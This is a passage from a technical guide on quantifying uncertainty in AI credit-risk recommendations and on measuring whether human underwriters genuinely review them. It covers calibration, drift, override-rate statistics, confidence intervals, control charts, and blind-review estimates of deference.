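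The applicant with the well-estimated 5% risk gets both outcomes, even though the recommendation to approve him is firm. The set covers what might happen to the loan, and people like him do sometimes default. The calculation doesn't use the bank's 10% cutoff or the standard error, so the two applicants at 8% get identical sets although one recommendation is far more doubtful than the other. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) makes the general point that the number of outcomes in a set is a coarse measure, because very different cases can produce the same set. Conformal methods for predicting quantities, such as the loss on a loan, can also leave out uncertainty in the estimate. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) describes one whose intervals adapt to each case but account only for chance.

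Saka treats a set with both outcomes as a signal to send the case to a person. That makes sense there because the model predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, and the prediction is the only thing to check. A lender that copied the rule would send every applicant between 4% and 15% to an underwriter, including many whose recommendations are safe.

The coverage figure is also an average, so a bank could reach 90% overall with 95% coverage for the four fifths of applicants who have long credit histories and only 70% for the rest. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes misread coverage as a promise about the individual case. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual without further assumptions. To check coverage, they propose that the bank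 build sets for a fresh batch of finished loans, mark whether each set contained the true outcome, and train a second model to predict the misses. If the predicted misses cluster among recent immigrants, for example, the bank knows that its 90% coverage does not hold for that group.

Exchangeability is also easily violated, because the economy and the applicants change. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds that people change how they work as they get used to an AI system. If underwriters start approving different applicants, the finished loans that the bank uses to set its thresholds also change.

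### Checking calibration

Both the bootstrap and conformal prediction start from the model's probabilities, so the bank has to check whether those match actual default rates. It sorts past loans into groups by estimated risk and counts the defaults in each group. Among 1,000 loans with estimates around 8%, it should find about 80 defaults, give or take about 17 by chance. If it finds 120, the group's true risk was about 12% and the model should have recommended declining those loans. The ensemble would not have revealed this error if all its members had learned it.

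Expected calibration error summarises the check in one number, the average gap between predicted and observed rates across the groups. Analysts often add a calibration intercept and slope, estimated by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, with the high risks too high and the low ones too low.

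*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) offers rules of thumb for poor calibration: an expected calibration error above 0.05, an intercept more than 0.5 from zero, or a slope outside the range 0.8 to 1.25. A bank should not rely on the expected calibration error alone, because it is an average and can hide an error near the cutoff, where it does the most damage. If nine of ten equal-sized groups are perfectly calibrated and the group just below the cutoff is off by 4 percentage points, the expected calibration error is only 0.004.

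Good calibration does not make each estimate reliable. A model that gave every applicant the bank's average default rate would be well calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish safer applicants from riskier ones. The bank also can't check one applicant's standard error directly, because it only sees whether she repays or defaults, not whether her true risk was 8%. But it can run old applications through the next version of the model. If the earlier version's uncertainty figures are useful, the recommendations it rated as uncertain should change much more often than those it rated as firm.

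### How calibration goes wrong

Calibration can get worse as conditions change. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on loans that LendingClub, a US online lender, made in 2013, and tested them on its loans from 2016. The models ranked the 2016 borrowers about as well as the 2013 ones, though not very well in either year. But the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the expected calibration error was 0.07 to 0.08. Raising every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale removed 64 to 93% of that error.

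A shift of that size would raise an estimate of 8% to between 12% and 13%. At a bank with a 10% cutoff, even the applicant whose standard error was 0.5 points would have been on the wrong side. A bootstrap standard error covers only the random variation from sampling past data and does not account for later changes in the world.

Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish why the default rate rose. Their data left out loans that were still running, so the later loans they studied may have been an unusual selection. Calculating the correction also required the 2016 outcomes, which a bank making decisions in 2016 would not have had.

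*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a worked example of the same pattern, in which the expected calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy falls only modestly. A bank that monitors only accuracy or ranking could easily miss the problem. Estimates can also go wrong when borrowers of each type behave as before but the mix of applicants changes. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) explains that a model can do worse because its applicants are now of a kind that was rare in its training data. This could happen at a bank that trained its model on data from salaried employees and then began lending to delivery drivers.

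The most recent loans would be the best guide to current conditions, but most of those that will default haven't done so yet. If a bank counts these as good loans, its model underestimates the risk of recent borrowers. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on US mortgages. Models trained on such provisional outcomes underestimated default rates for the six most recent years of loans by a median of 59 to 66%. An error of that size would turn a true default rate of 10% into a prediction of about 4%.

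A bank can estimate how many new loans will eventually default by adjusting for their age. If 40% of the eventual defaults among older loans occurred within two years, and 2% of a new group has defaulted after two years, the bank should expect about 5% of the new group to default in total. For mortgages, Yin and colleagues found that this correction cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18 to 42% during the crisis of 2006 to 2012, when banks would have needed it most.

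A bank never observes whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect using a rare sample of 1,967 loans that the lender Monedo had approved at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans approved in the normal way. A model that passes a calibration check on approved loans may therefore be badly wrong about applicants in general. The paper gets much better estimates of a model's performance by including the declined applicants and simulating their outcomes from existing risk scores.

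Overrides make this worse. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that when staff overrule a model using information it lacks, the missing outcomes depend on factors that nobody can reconstruct from the model's data. Just above the cutoff, the bank may see outcomes only for borrowers whom underwriters approved against the recommendation. If the underwriters chose well, these borrowers default less often than the model predicts, so the model seems too strict even if it is right about the applicants they declined.

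### Applicants with thin credit files

The estimates are less accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, compared a widely used US credit score with later defaults and found that the score predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. In their model of the mortgage market, the standard deviation of the score's random error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

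Suppose the standard errors of a bank's estimates differed by the same ratio. For an applicant with an estimated risk of 8% and a standard error of 1 point, the chance that the true risk exceeds 10% is about 2%. With a standard error of 2.2 points, it is about 18%. If the bank sent applications to an underwriter whenever this chance was above 10%, it would review the second applicant and not the first, although both have the same estimated risk. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such thresholds, though neutral on paper, can amount to unlawful discrimination in the UK. The bank should at least compare how often it flags applicants from each group and how long the flagged applicants wait.

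Better modelling doesn't solve this. Blattner and Nelson tried training separate models for each group and giving some groups more weight, but neither narrowed the gap much. Differences in credit records, such as fewer past loans or a shorter history, explained about half of the gap.

The bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty about applicants with thin files. Suppose that thousands of applicants with almost no credit history default at an average rate of 8%. All 100 models will then predict about 8% for each of them, and the standard error will be small. But some of these people have a risk of 3% and others 15%, and an underwriter who looks at their rent payments might be able to tell them apart. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) uses a model of lending to show that weak data pulls applicants' scores towards the average of their group. A small standard error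 therefore doesn't mean that an underwriter has nothing to add. The bank should record how much information each estimate is based on as well as how much the models' predictions vary.

Calibration errors in different groups can also cancel out. If three quarters of the applicants with estimates of 8% have a true default rate of 6% and the rest have a true rate of 14%, the overall rate is exactly 8%. The bank would find the problem only by checking each group separately, and small groups may have too few defaults to measure their rates precisely.

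### Confidence scores from language models

Banks increasingly use language models to read documents and draft credit proposals, as in the "AI Approver Assistant" that the FSB described. There are two common ways to get a confidence score from such a model. The first is to ask the model for a percentage, or to ask whether its answer is true and read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". The second is to ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups. For example, if 19 of 20 answers give the same annual income, the score is high.

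Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that both methods measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. A model that mistakes a monthly income for an annual one may do so all 20 times, which would make its answer look certain. They also found that different methods rate different answers as doubtful. When they compared the 10% of questions in one set that each of three methods rated most uncertain, any two of the lists shared only about 15% to 37% of their questions.

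Chen and colleagues discuss several objections, including that consistency separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well in published tests. They reply that easy cases dominate those averages, and that the errors a model makes consistently are the most dangerous because nobody notices them. Both points seem right, so a bank has good reason to check a figure when the answers vary widely, but not to skip the check when they are identical.

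Their criticism does not apply to ensembles of separately trained models, which are too expensive for most users of large language models. It also does not apply to a classifier trained on answers that people have marked as right or wrong. A bank is well placed to build such a classifier because it has many old loan files in which staff have verified the figures.

The probabilities that language models state can be poorly calibrated. Saka asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the probability of a violation in each of 200 human rights cases, and their expected calibration errors were 0.16 and 0.21. Some of this error may be due to the sample, in which half the cases were violations, compared with about 90% in the full test set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that larger models tend to be better calibrated at first, but that training on human feedback worsens calibration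 at every size. A bank should therefore test a model's stated confidence on its own documents before relying on it.

### What to store for each case

The bank has to save the uncertainty estimate when the model makes the recommendation. If it calculates the estimate a year later with a retrained model, it gets the uncertainty of a recommendation that the underwriter never saw.

| Item | Example | Details to keep |
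|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 8.0% default risk | The unrounded number, before and after any recalibration |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 3 points; 27 of 100 models above the cutoff | The method, and how much credit history the applicant had |
| Cutoff | 10% | The cutoff for this product on this date |
| Model version | Version 4.2, recalibrated in March | For a language model, also the prompt and settings |
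| Whether the reviewer saw the uncertainty | Yes, as a yellow flag, before deciding | The exact wording or symbol, and when it appeared |

Numbers are more useful than labels such as "low confidence" because the bank may later change its cutoff. If the cutoff moves from 10% to 9%, the bank can recalculate the uncertainty of every old recommendation from its estimate and standard error, which it couldn't do from a label.

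The last row affects how the bank can interpret its divergence rate. Suppose underwriters change 12% of the uncertain recommendations and 2% of the firm ones. If they never saw the uncertainty, they probably found the doubtful cases by reading the files. If a yellow flag marked those cases, some underwriters may have reacted to the flag rather than to the file.

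## Calculating divergence and its margin of error

Once a bank has saved each recommendation, final decision and uncertainty estimate, it can calculate its divergence rate with one division:

divergence rate = reviewed cases in which the final decision differs from the recommendation ÷ all reviewed cases

The override rate includes only the cases in which a person reversed the recommended outcome. If underwriters review 10,000 loan applications in a year, reverse 400 recommendations and change the price or amount of another 600 loans, the divergence rate is 10% and the override rate is 4%.

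### Choosing the denominator

Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, defines the override rate for credit ratings similarly, as the share of ratings whose final grade differs from the one the model proposed. This definition works for ratings of large companies and other banks, where experts review every rating. In consumer lending, the system decides many applications without human review. The FDIC's credit card manual nevertheless divides overrides by all applicants in its chapter *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007).

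Like the OCC's two rates, this rate includes files that nobody reviewed, so it can change even when the underwriters' work stays the same. If 50,000 people apply and underwriters reverse 400 of the 10,000 recommendations they see, the rate is 0.8%. Another 50,000 automatic decisions would halve the rate to 0.4%. Fully automated cases have to stay out of the denominator because nobody had a chance to disagree with them.

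The same applies to cases where the bank's rules forbid an override. Tasche describes banks that allow experts to lower a rating but not to raise it, and banks that allow no changes to the best grades. If a reviewer can't change a rating, the bank can't tell from the unchanged rating whether she agreed with it.

The two directions need separate rates:

high-side override rate = reviewed applications the model would approve but the person declines ÷ reviewed applications the model would approve

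low-side override rate = reviewed applications the model would decline but the person approves ÷ reviewed applications the model would decline

Suppose the model recommended approving 8,000 of the 10,000 reviewed applications and declining 2,000. Underwriters declined 160 of the 8,000, a high-side rate of 2%, and approved 240 of the 2,000, a low-side rate of 12%. The overall rate of 4% is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of recommendations of each kind. If the underwriters had seen 5,000 of each and reversed them at the same rates, they would have reversed 100 approvals and 600 declines, and the overall rate would have been 7%.

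An imbalance between upward and downward changes can also indicate a fault in the model. If experts raise many more ratings than they lower, Tasche suggests checking whether the model overestimates default risk.

### Edits, escalations and withdrawn applications

Many cases don't end in a plain approval or refusal, and a bank should decide how to count them before it looks at the results.

| What happened | How to count it |
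|---|---|
| The underwriter approved the loan but changed its terms | A divergence, not an override |
| The underwriter corrected an input and the model changed its recommendation | Compare the final decision with the first recommendation, and label the case as an input correction |
| The underwriter passed the file to a senior colleague | One case, which the bank counts when the colleague decides |
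| The applicant withdrew before anyone decided | Leave it out of the rate, but report how many there were |
| The bank approved the loan and the applicant turned it down | Count it, because the bank made a decision |
| The model produced no recommendation | Leave it out, because there is nothing to compare |

When the AI drafts a document, almost every approver will edit something. The Open Risk Manual separates overrides that modify a decision from those that cancel it, and a bank can sort edits in a similar way. A corrected revenue figure or a new conclusion counts as a divergence, but a reworded sentence doesn't.

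Referrals to a senior colleague can hide much of the disagreement. For example, an underwriter might refer 100 doubtful files out of 1,000 and reverse the AI's recommendation on ten of the other 900. If the senior colleague reverses 30 of the referred files, the correct divergence rate is 4%, but a bank that ignores referrals reports 1.1%. The bank should also show the 10% referral rate in the underwriter's own record, since referring a doubtful file is a sign of having read it. In fraud work, "escalate" may be one of the outcomes the model recommends, in which case the bank compares it with the analyst's decision like any other outcome.

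Withdrawals are harder, because applicants may give up when an underwriter keeps asking for documents. If 300 people withdrew in addition to the 10,000 whose cases reached a decision, the override rate would have been 3.9% if underwriters had followed the recommendation in all 300 cases and 6.8% if they had reversed it in all of them. Customers also refuse some offers, which is why the FDIC separates the approval rate from the booking rate. A bank that counts only booked loans misses every low-side override whose applicant went elsewhere.

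Excluding fraudulent applications when measuring oversight would be a mistake, because it would remove some of the clearest examples of useful review, such as an underwriter declining an application after finding that the employer doesn't exist. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide mainly for small UK lenders, suggests that these applications may be worth excluding for a different purpose, which is checking how well a model performs.

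Each override also needs a reason code. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the US credit scoring company FICO, advises lenders to avoid vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". Specific codes let the bank exclude policy overrides, in which underwriters only applied a rule from head office. If 150 of the 400 overrides were policy overrides, 250 remain among the other 9,850 cases, or about 2.5%.

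### Changed prices and limits

For a changed price or limit, the bank can calculate two gaps:

signed gap = final term − recommended term

absolute gap = the same difference without its sign

The average of the signed gaps shows whether underwriters tend to go above or below the model's recommendations, and the average of the absolute gaps shows how far they depart from them in either direction. Suppose the model recommends an interest rate of 9% for four borrowers, and one underwriter charges them 8%, 8.5%, 9.5% and 10%. The signed gaps average zero and the absolute gaps average 0.75 percentage points. Another underwriter charges all four 8.25%, which gives the same absolute average but a signed average of −0.75 percentage points. The bank may want to ask the first underwriter about consistency and the second about discounts.

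A negative divergence favours the borrower if it refers to an interest rate but disadvantages them if it refers to a credit limit. Asurity applies "low-side" to any terms more favourable to the applicant than the algorithm's. A bank could similarly reverse the sign for interest rates so that a positive divergence always means better treatment.

The averages should cover only loans that both the model and the person would approve, because a declined applicant has no final price. The bank should also report a separate average for the loans whose rates underwriters changed. If underwriters cut the rate by 2 points for five borrowers in 100 and leave the rest unchanged, the average cut over all loans is only 0.1 points, which hides a large discount for a few people.

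Rounding a limit from $7,940 to $8,000 is hardly a disagreement, so the bank can set a minimum size for what it reports as a divergence. It should still store the smaller changes. Tasche describes some banks that forbid overrides of less than a certain number of grades, so small disagreements there are not recorded.

### Two banks with the same override rate

Now take two banks that each review 10,000 applications and sort them into bands by recommendation uncertainty.

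| Uncertainty | Cases at each bank | Bank A overrides | Bank A rate | Bank B overrides | Bank B rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 70 | 1% | 280 | 4% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 80 | 4% |
| High | 1,000 | 230 | 23% | 40 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 400 | 4% |

Both banks would report an overall override rate of 4%, but the rate differs between the high and low bands by 22 percentage points at Bank A and not at all at Bank B. The high band holds a tenth of the cases. Bank A's underwriters made 57.5% of their overrides in that band, while Bank B's made 10%, the share expected if they had picked files at random.

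A bank can summarise the pattern as a difference or as a ratio (23 to 1 at Bank A). The difference is usually safer. If Bank A's underwriters had made 35 overrides in the low band instead of 70, the ratio would have doubled to 46, while the difference would have grown by only half a percentage point.

### The margin of error

Bank B's underwriters overrode 40 of 1,000 high-uncertainty recommendations last year. The bank wants to know how often they tend to override such recommendations, but another 1,000 similar cases might have produced 33 overrides or 48. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well.

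The textbook formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of cases. It is unreliable for rare events. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true rate is 0.5%, this interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% with 592.

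The sudden drop occurs because overrides are counted in whole numbers. With one override, the interval ends just above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 cases but just below it at 592, so it no longer includes the true rate. A bank with that true rate would see exactly one override about 15% of the time, so one extra case lowers coverage by about 15 percentage points.

The Wilson interval avoids most of this trouble. For every possible true rate, it asks how far the observed rate would normally stray from it, and it keeps the true rates for which the observed one is within 1.96 standard errors. The result, with z = 1.96, is:

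centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 40 overrides in 1,000 cases, the centre is 4.18% and the margin is 1.22 points, so the interval runs from 2.95% to 5.40%. Bank A's 230 overrides give an interval of 20.5% to 25.7%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the two rates. With a tenth of the data, four overrides in 100 cases, the interval would run from 1.6% to 9.8%.

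Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they prefer a simpler method by Agresti and Coull. At the 95% level, this amounts to adding two overrides and two agreements to the data and then using the textbook formula. Here that makes 42 overrides in 1,004 cases and gives an interval of 2.9% to 5.4%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

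All these formulas treat the cases as independent. In practice one underwriter decides many of them, and a cautious underwriter will be cautious in file after file. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* deals with this sort of problem by replacing n with an effective sample size. If 20 underwriters decided 50 cases each, and decisions by the same underwriter have a correlation of 0.05, the effective size is:

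1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 290

The interval widens to between 2.3% and 6.9%. This wider interval is right if Bank B wants to know how underwriters like these generally behave, including ones it hasn't hired yet.

### When a reviewer has no overrides

An underwriter who overrides 4% of the model's recommendations in the long run has a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of agreeing with all 50 in a sample. Agreement on 50 out of 50 therefore doesn't by itself show a manager that the underwriter isn't reading the files.

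The bank can also turn the question round and ask how high her true rate could be. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which 50 agreements in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

Her record is therefore consistent with both a true rate of zero and a rate well above the bank's average. She would have to review 299 cases without an override to bring the upper bound below 1%.

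A run of agreements is stronger evidence when colleagues often disagree with the model on similar cases. Underwriters at Bank A reverse 23% of high-uncertainty recommendations. An underwriter who reversed them at that rate would have only about a 4% chance of agreeing with 12 in a row. Twelve agreements on high-uncertainty cases are therefore stronger evidence than 50 on ordinary ones, so a bank with few cases per reviewer should look at the high-uncertainty cases first.

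### Comparing reviewers fairly

Underwriters rarely get the same mix of files. For example, two underwriters at Bank A each review 500 files. The first has a difficult mix of 100 low-uncertainty, 150 medium-uncertainty and 250 high-uncertainty files. She overrides the AI on 40 of them, a rate of 8%, double the bank's average. The second has 480 low-uncertainty, 15 medium-uncertainty and five high-uncertainty files, and overrides the AI on 15, a rate of 3%.

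To adjust for case mix, the bank works out how many overrides each would have made at its usual rate for each band:

expected overrides = (low cases × 1%) + (medium cases × 5%) + (high cases × 23%)

This gives 66 expected overrides for the first underwriter and 6.7 for the second. She made 0.61 times her expected number and he made 2.2 times his, so the raw rates rank them in the wrong order. Multiplying each ratio by the bank's average rate of 4% gives adjusted rates of 2.4% and 9%. Chance doesn't account for her shortfall, because the standard deviation of her count is only about seven overrides.

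The expected number should also adjust for the product and for whether the model recommended approval. It should not adjust for anything the reviewer controls, such as the time spent on each file, because that would hide the behaviour the bank is trying to find. The method compares reviewers only with one another, so if nobody at the bank reads the files, the expected number is close to zero and every reviewer looks normal.

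Statisticians who compare hospital death rates face the same problem and use funnel plots. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* describes a chart with the adjusted ratio on one axis and the expected number on the other. Control limits around the average narrow as the expected number grows, because chance matters less in large samples. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a UK summary of work by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, adds that the limits shouldn't narrow indefinitely, since risk adjustment is never complete. For an analyst who reviews 20,000 alerts a year and overrides 4% of them, the standard error is only 0.14 percentage points. An override rate half a point below average would look alarming, but could easily come from handling more business customers than colleagues do.

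Partial pooling deals with reviewers who have few cases, by pulling their rates towards the group average:

pooled rate = (overrides + m × group average) ÷ (cases + m)

Here m is the weight given to the group average, measured in cases. The bank estimates it from how much reviewers differ beyond what chance would produce. If the group average is 4% and the standard deviation of the true rates is about 1.4 percentage points, m is about 200. The underwriter with no overrides in 50 cases then has an estimated rate of 8 ÷ 250, or 3.2%. One with no overrides in 1,000 cases has an estimated rate of 8 ÷ 1,200, or 0.7%.

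Pooled rates are better than raw ones for ranking reviewers, because raw rankings put the people with the fewest cases at the top and bottom. But a new employee who never opens a file will still have a pooled rate of 3.2% after 50 cases, so a normal pooled rate doesn't show that a reviewer reads the files.

Testing many people at once produces false alarms. If a bank has 200 reviewers who all behave alike and flags anyone outside the 95% limits, it will flag about ten of them. If each has reviewed 50 cases and has a true override rate of 4%, about 26 will have no overrides.

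The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The bank then flags a reviewer only if a result as extreme as theirs had less than a 0.025% chance of occurring. A reviewer with no overrides would need 204 cases to be flagged, compared with 74 in a single test. A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the people the bank flags. It suits a bank that will follow up each flag with a conversation, since a few false alarms then do little harm.

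### Following the rate over time

A control chart plots the override rate each month against limits based on a period when the process was stable. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the average:

average ± 3 × √(average × (1 − average) ÷ cases that month)

With an average override rate of 4% and 1,000 cases a month, the limits are about 2.1% and 5.9%. If nothing has changed, the rate should fall outside them in about three months out of 1,000. Fair4All Finance mentions confidence intervals as one way to set tolerances, because they widen when there are fewer cases. Its worked example for default rates instead uses a fixed band of 10% either side of the prediction. A band like that around 4% would run from 3.6% to 4.4%, and the override rate would fall outside it by chance in nearly half of all months.

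With 216 cases a month or fewer, the chart's lower limit is zero or below, so even a month with no overrides doesn't count as unusual. The chart therefore can't detect overrides becoming too rare, which is the problem that matters most here. Fair4All Finance suggests grouping months into quarters or years when volumes are small.

The chart is also slow to detect gradual change. If the true rate falls from 4% to 3%, a bank with 1,000 cases a month has only about a 5% chance each month of observing a rate below the lower limit, so detection takes about a year and a half on average. A cumulative sum chart is quicker because it adds up small shortfalls. Each month the bank adds 35 to the previous total, subtracts the number of overrides, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. At the normal 40 overrides a month, the total stays near zero, but at 30 it grows by five a month. With an alarm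 at 25, the bank would typically detect the change after five or six months.

The overall override rate can change when the mix of cases changes, even if nobody behaves differently. If the high band at Bank A grew from 10% to 20% of cases and the low band shrank to 60%, the overall rate would rise from 4% to 6.2%, above the upper limit. The bank should therefore chart each band separately, or chart the ratio of actual to expected overrides.

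A bank also needs a new baseline when it changes the model. The FDIC accepts that overrides may rise for a while after a switch to a new scoring system, until staff trust it. FICO treats an override rate that keeps rising as a possible sign that staff are losing confidence in the model.

Tasche proposes a limit that doesn't depend on the bank's history. It starts from the accuracy ratio, which is 0 for a model that can't tell future defaulters from other borrowers and 1 for a perfect one. Under simple assumptions about the scores, the share of borrowers the model would put on the wrong side of a line between "safe" and "risky" is:

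natural error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹((accuracy ratio + 1) ÷ 2) ÷ √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with an accuracy ratio of 0.8 has a natural error rate of 18%, and one with a ratio of 0.5 has a rate of 32%. Tasche argues that experts should not override a larger share of ratings than the model's natural error rate, because a higher share would mean that they are changing correct ratings or that the model is weaker than the bank thought.

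This upper limit is generous, since experts can't identify most of the errors in advance. Both example banks, at 4%, are far below it. The formula also sets no lower limit. Tasche notes that a rate below the natural error rate may mean either that experts missed mistakes or that the model is better than expected, so the formula does little to detect reviewers who approve everything.

### Errors in the uncertainty bands

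Comparing the bands assumes that the bank has put each case in the right one. Uncertainty estimates are imperfect, and mistakes make the bands look more alike than they are. This would happen at Bank A if some of its labels were wrong but its underwriters still responded to what is in the file and overrode at the same rates as before.

| Label | Truly low | Truly medium | Truly high | Overrides | Observed rate |
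|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,600 | 200 | 200 | 122 | 1.7% |
| Medium | 200 | 1,600 | 200 | 128 | 6.4% |
| High | 200 | 200 | 600 | 150 | 15.0% |

The difference between the high and low bands shrinks from 22 points to about 13, although the underwriters are just as attentive as before. If the labels were random, every band would show about 4% and Bank A would look like Bank B. A bank whose true rate is 4% in every band will still show 4% however many random errors it makes in sorting cases, so a steep pattern is harder to produce by accident than a flat one.

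That holds only if the errors are unrelated to the overrides. A model may be overconfident about applicants with thin credit files, and the bank would then label many of them as low uncertainty. If underwriters often find useful information about these applicants, the override rate in the low band rises and the pattern becomes flatter. Splitting each band by length of credit history would show this. The pattern can also become steeper if reviewers react to the label rather than to the file.

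If the bank knows how often it mislabels cases, it can calculate the true rates from the observed ones. The table gives three equations, one for each row, with three unknown rates. But the calculation magnifies chance variation, and a bank seldom knows its labelling error rates well. A more practical check is to move the boundaries between the bands a little, or to sort the cases again with a second uncertainty estimate, and see whether the difference remains.

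## What a divergence rate can and cannot show about oversight

More cases and better uncertainty labels make a divergence rate more precise, but they don't show whether a reviewer who agreed with the model had read the file.

### Deference and real agreement

Suppose reviewers defer to the model in a share d of cases, which means that they adopt its recommendation without forming a judgement of their own. In the other cases they decide for themselves and agree with the model at a rate a. The bank then observes:

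observed agreement = d + (1 − d) × a

If a bank observes 96% agreement, its reviewers may never defer to the model and agree with it on their own judgement 96% of the time (d = 0, a = 0.96). They may also defer in 80% of cases and agree in 80% of the rest, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 is also 0.96. The agreement rate gives one equation with two unknowns, so any deference rate from zero to 96% fits the data, however many cases the bank collects. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) makes the general point that researchers have to infer people's strategies for relying on AI, because behaviour doesn't reveal them directly.

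Blind review supplies the missing number. If reviewers decide before they see the recommendation, they can't defer to it, so their agreement rate is an estimate of a. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of deference:

d = (observed agreement − a) ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose reviewers decide 200 randomly chosen files blind and agree with the model on 160. Then a is 80% and d is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%. The 95% interval for a runs from 74% to 85%, which puts d between about 73% and 85%.

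The estimate is much less precise when the model and the reviewers nearly always agree. If they agree on 188 of the 200 blind files, a is 94% and d is 33%, but the interval for d runs from zero to about 61%. With 2,000 blind files, it would still run from 21% to 44%. A bank with a very good model therefore needs many blind reviews to find out whether reviewers are checking its recommendations.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers were equally likely to defer whether or not they would have disagreed with the recommendation. In 1,000 files, blind agreement of 80% implies 200 disagreements, but the bank sees only 40 overrides. So 160 of the 200 disagreements, or 80%, disappeared once reviewers could see the recommendation. Without the assumption, the bank can't apply that 80% to all 1,000 files. Reviewers could have deferred in as few as 16% of files, if they skipped only those 160 (perhaps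 because they were the longest), or in as many as 96%, if they read only the 40 they overrode.

Some of the lost disagreements may also be improvements. An underwriter who has misread an income figure might see the recommendation, check the file again and correctly change her mind. The formula counts this as deference, although she did what the bank would want. Recording her decision before and after she sees the recommendation shows that she changed her mind, but not whether she had a good reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used a sequential design, in which people typically answer once alone and again with advice. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so they are a weak guide to how professional underwriters behave.

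The bank must also assume that people judge files the same way in a blind review as on an ordinary day. They may take more care because they know someone will compare their answers, or do worse without a useful second opinion. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

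Finally, d is an average. A figure of 80% could mean that every reviewer skips four files in five, or that four reviewers in five never read the files. The bank would have to estimate d for each reviewer to tell these apart, and few reviewers will do enough blind reviews for that.

### Why overrides cluster near the cutoff

Reviewers who think for themselves probably override uncertain recommendations more often than firm ones, but reviewers whose judgement is erratic do too.

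Suppose a bank's model recommends declining applicants whose estimated default risk is above 10%. An underwriter reads each file and makes her own estimate, which equals the model's plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. She has no information beyond what the model uses, and she overrides its recommendation whenever the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

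| Model's estimate | Distance from the cutoff | Recommendations she reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.5 standard deviations | 31% |
| 8% | 1 standard deviation | 16% |
| 6% | 2 standard deviations | 2.3% |
| 4% | 3 standard deviations | 0.13% |

A reviewer who departs from the AI's recommendations only through random error will still override them much more often as uncertainty rises, but her overrides are worth nothing. Such errors can come from tiredness, mood or the file she read before. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of judges who handed out longer juvenile sentences after unexpected defeats for Louisiana State University's football team. Random error alone could produce Bank A's override rates of 1%, 5% and 23% in the earlier example, if typical cases in its three bands were about 2.3, 1.6 and 0.7 standard deviations from the cutoff.

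A steep pattern is still fairly good evidence that some reviewers are judging risk for themselves, if the bank hid the uncertainty scores from them. Reviewers who always defer make no overrides in any band, and those who click at random override at the same rate in every band. But the pattern doesn't show how many reviewers are using their own judgment. If the erratic underwriter deferred without reading the file in 80% of cases, her override rate would fall from 16% to 3.2% at one standard deviation and from 0.13% to 0.026% at three, but the ratio between the two rates would stay the same.

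A flat override rate across risk bands is also ambiguous. An underwriter might telephone every applicant's employer and find that 4% of the employers don't exist. If invented employers are as common among applicants at 3% risk as among those at 9%, she will reverse 4% of approvals in every band. Her review is excellent, but a bank that looked only for overrides near the cutoff would suspect her of not reading the files. The problems she finds need not be more common where the model is uncertain, because the model's uncertainty doesn't account for information it was never given.

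The bank therefore can't tell from the slope whether overrides reflect useful information or noise. To find out, it has to check whether the overrides predict what borrowers later do.

### Which outcomes the bank can see

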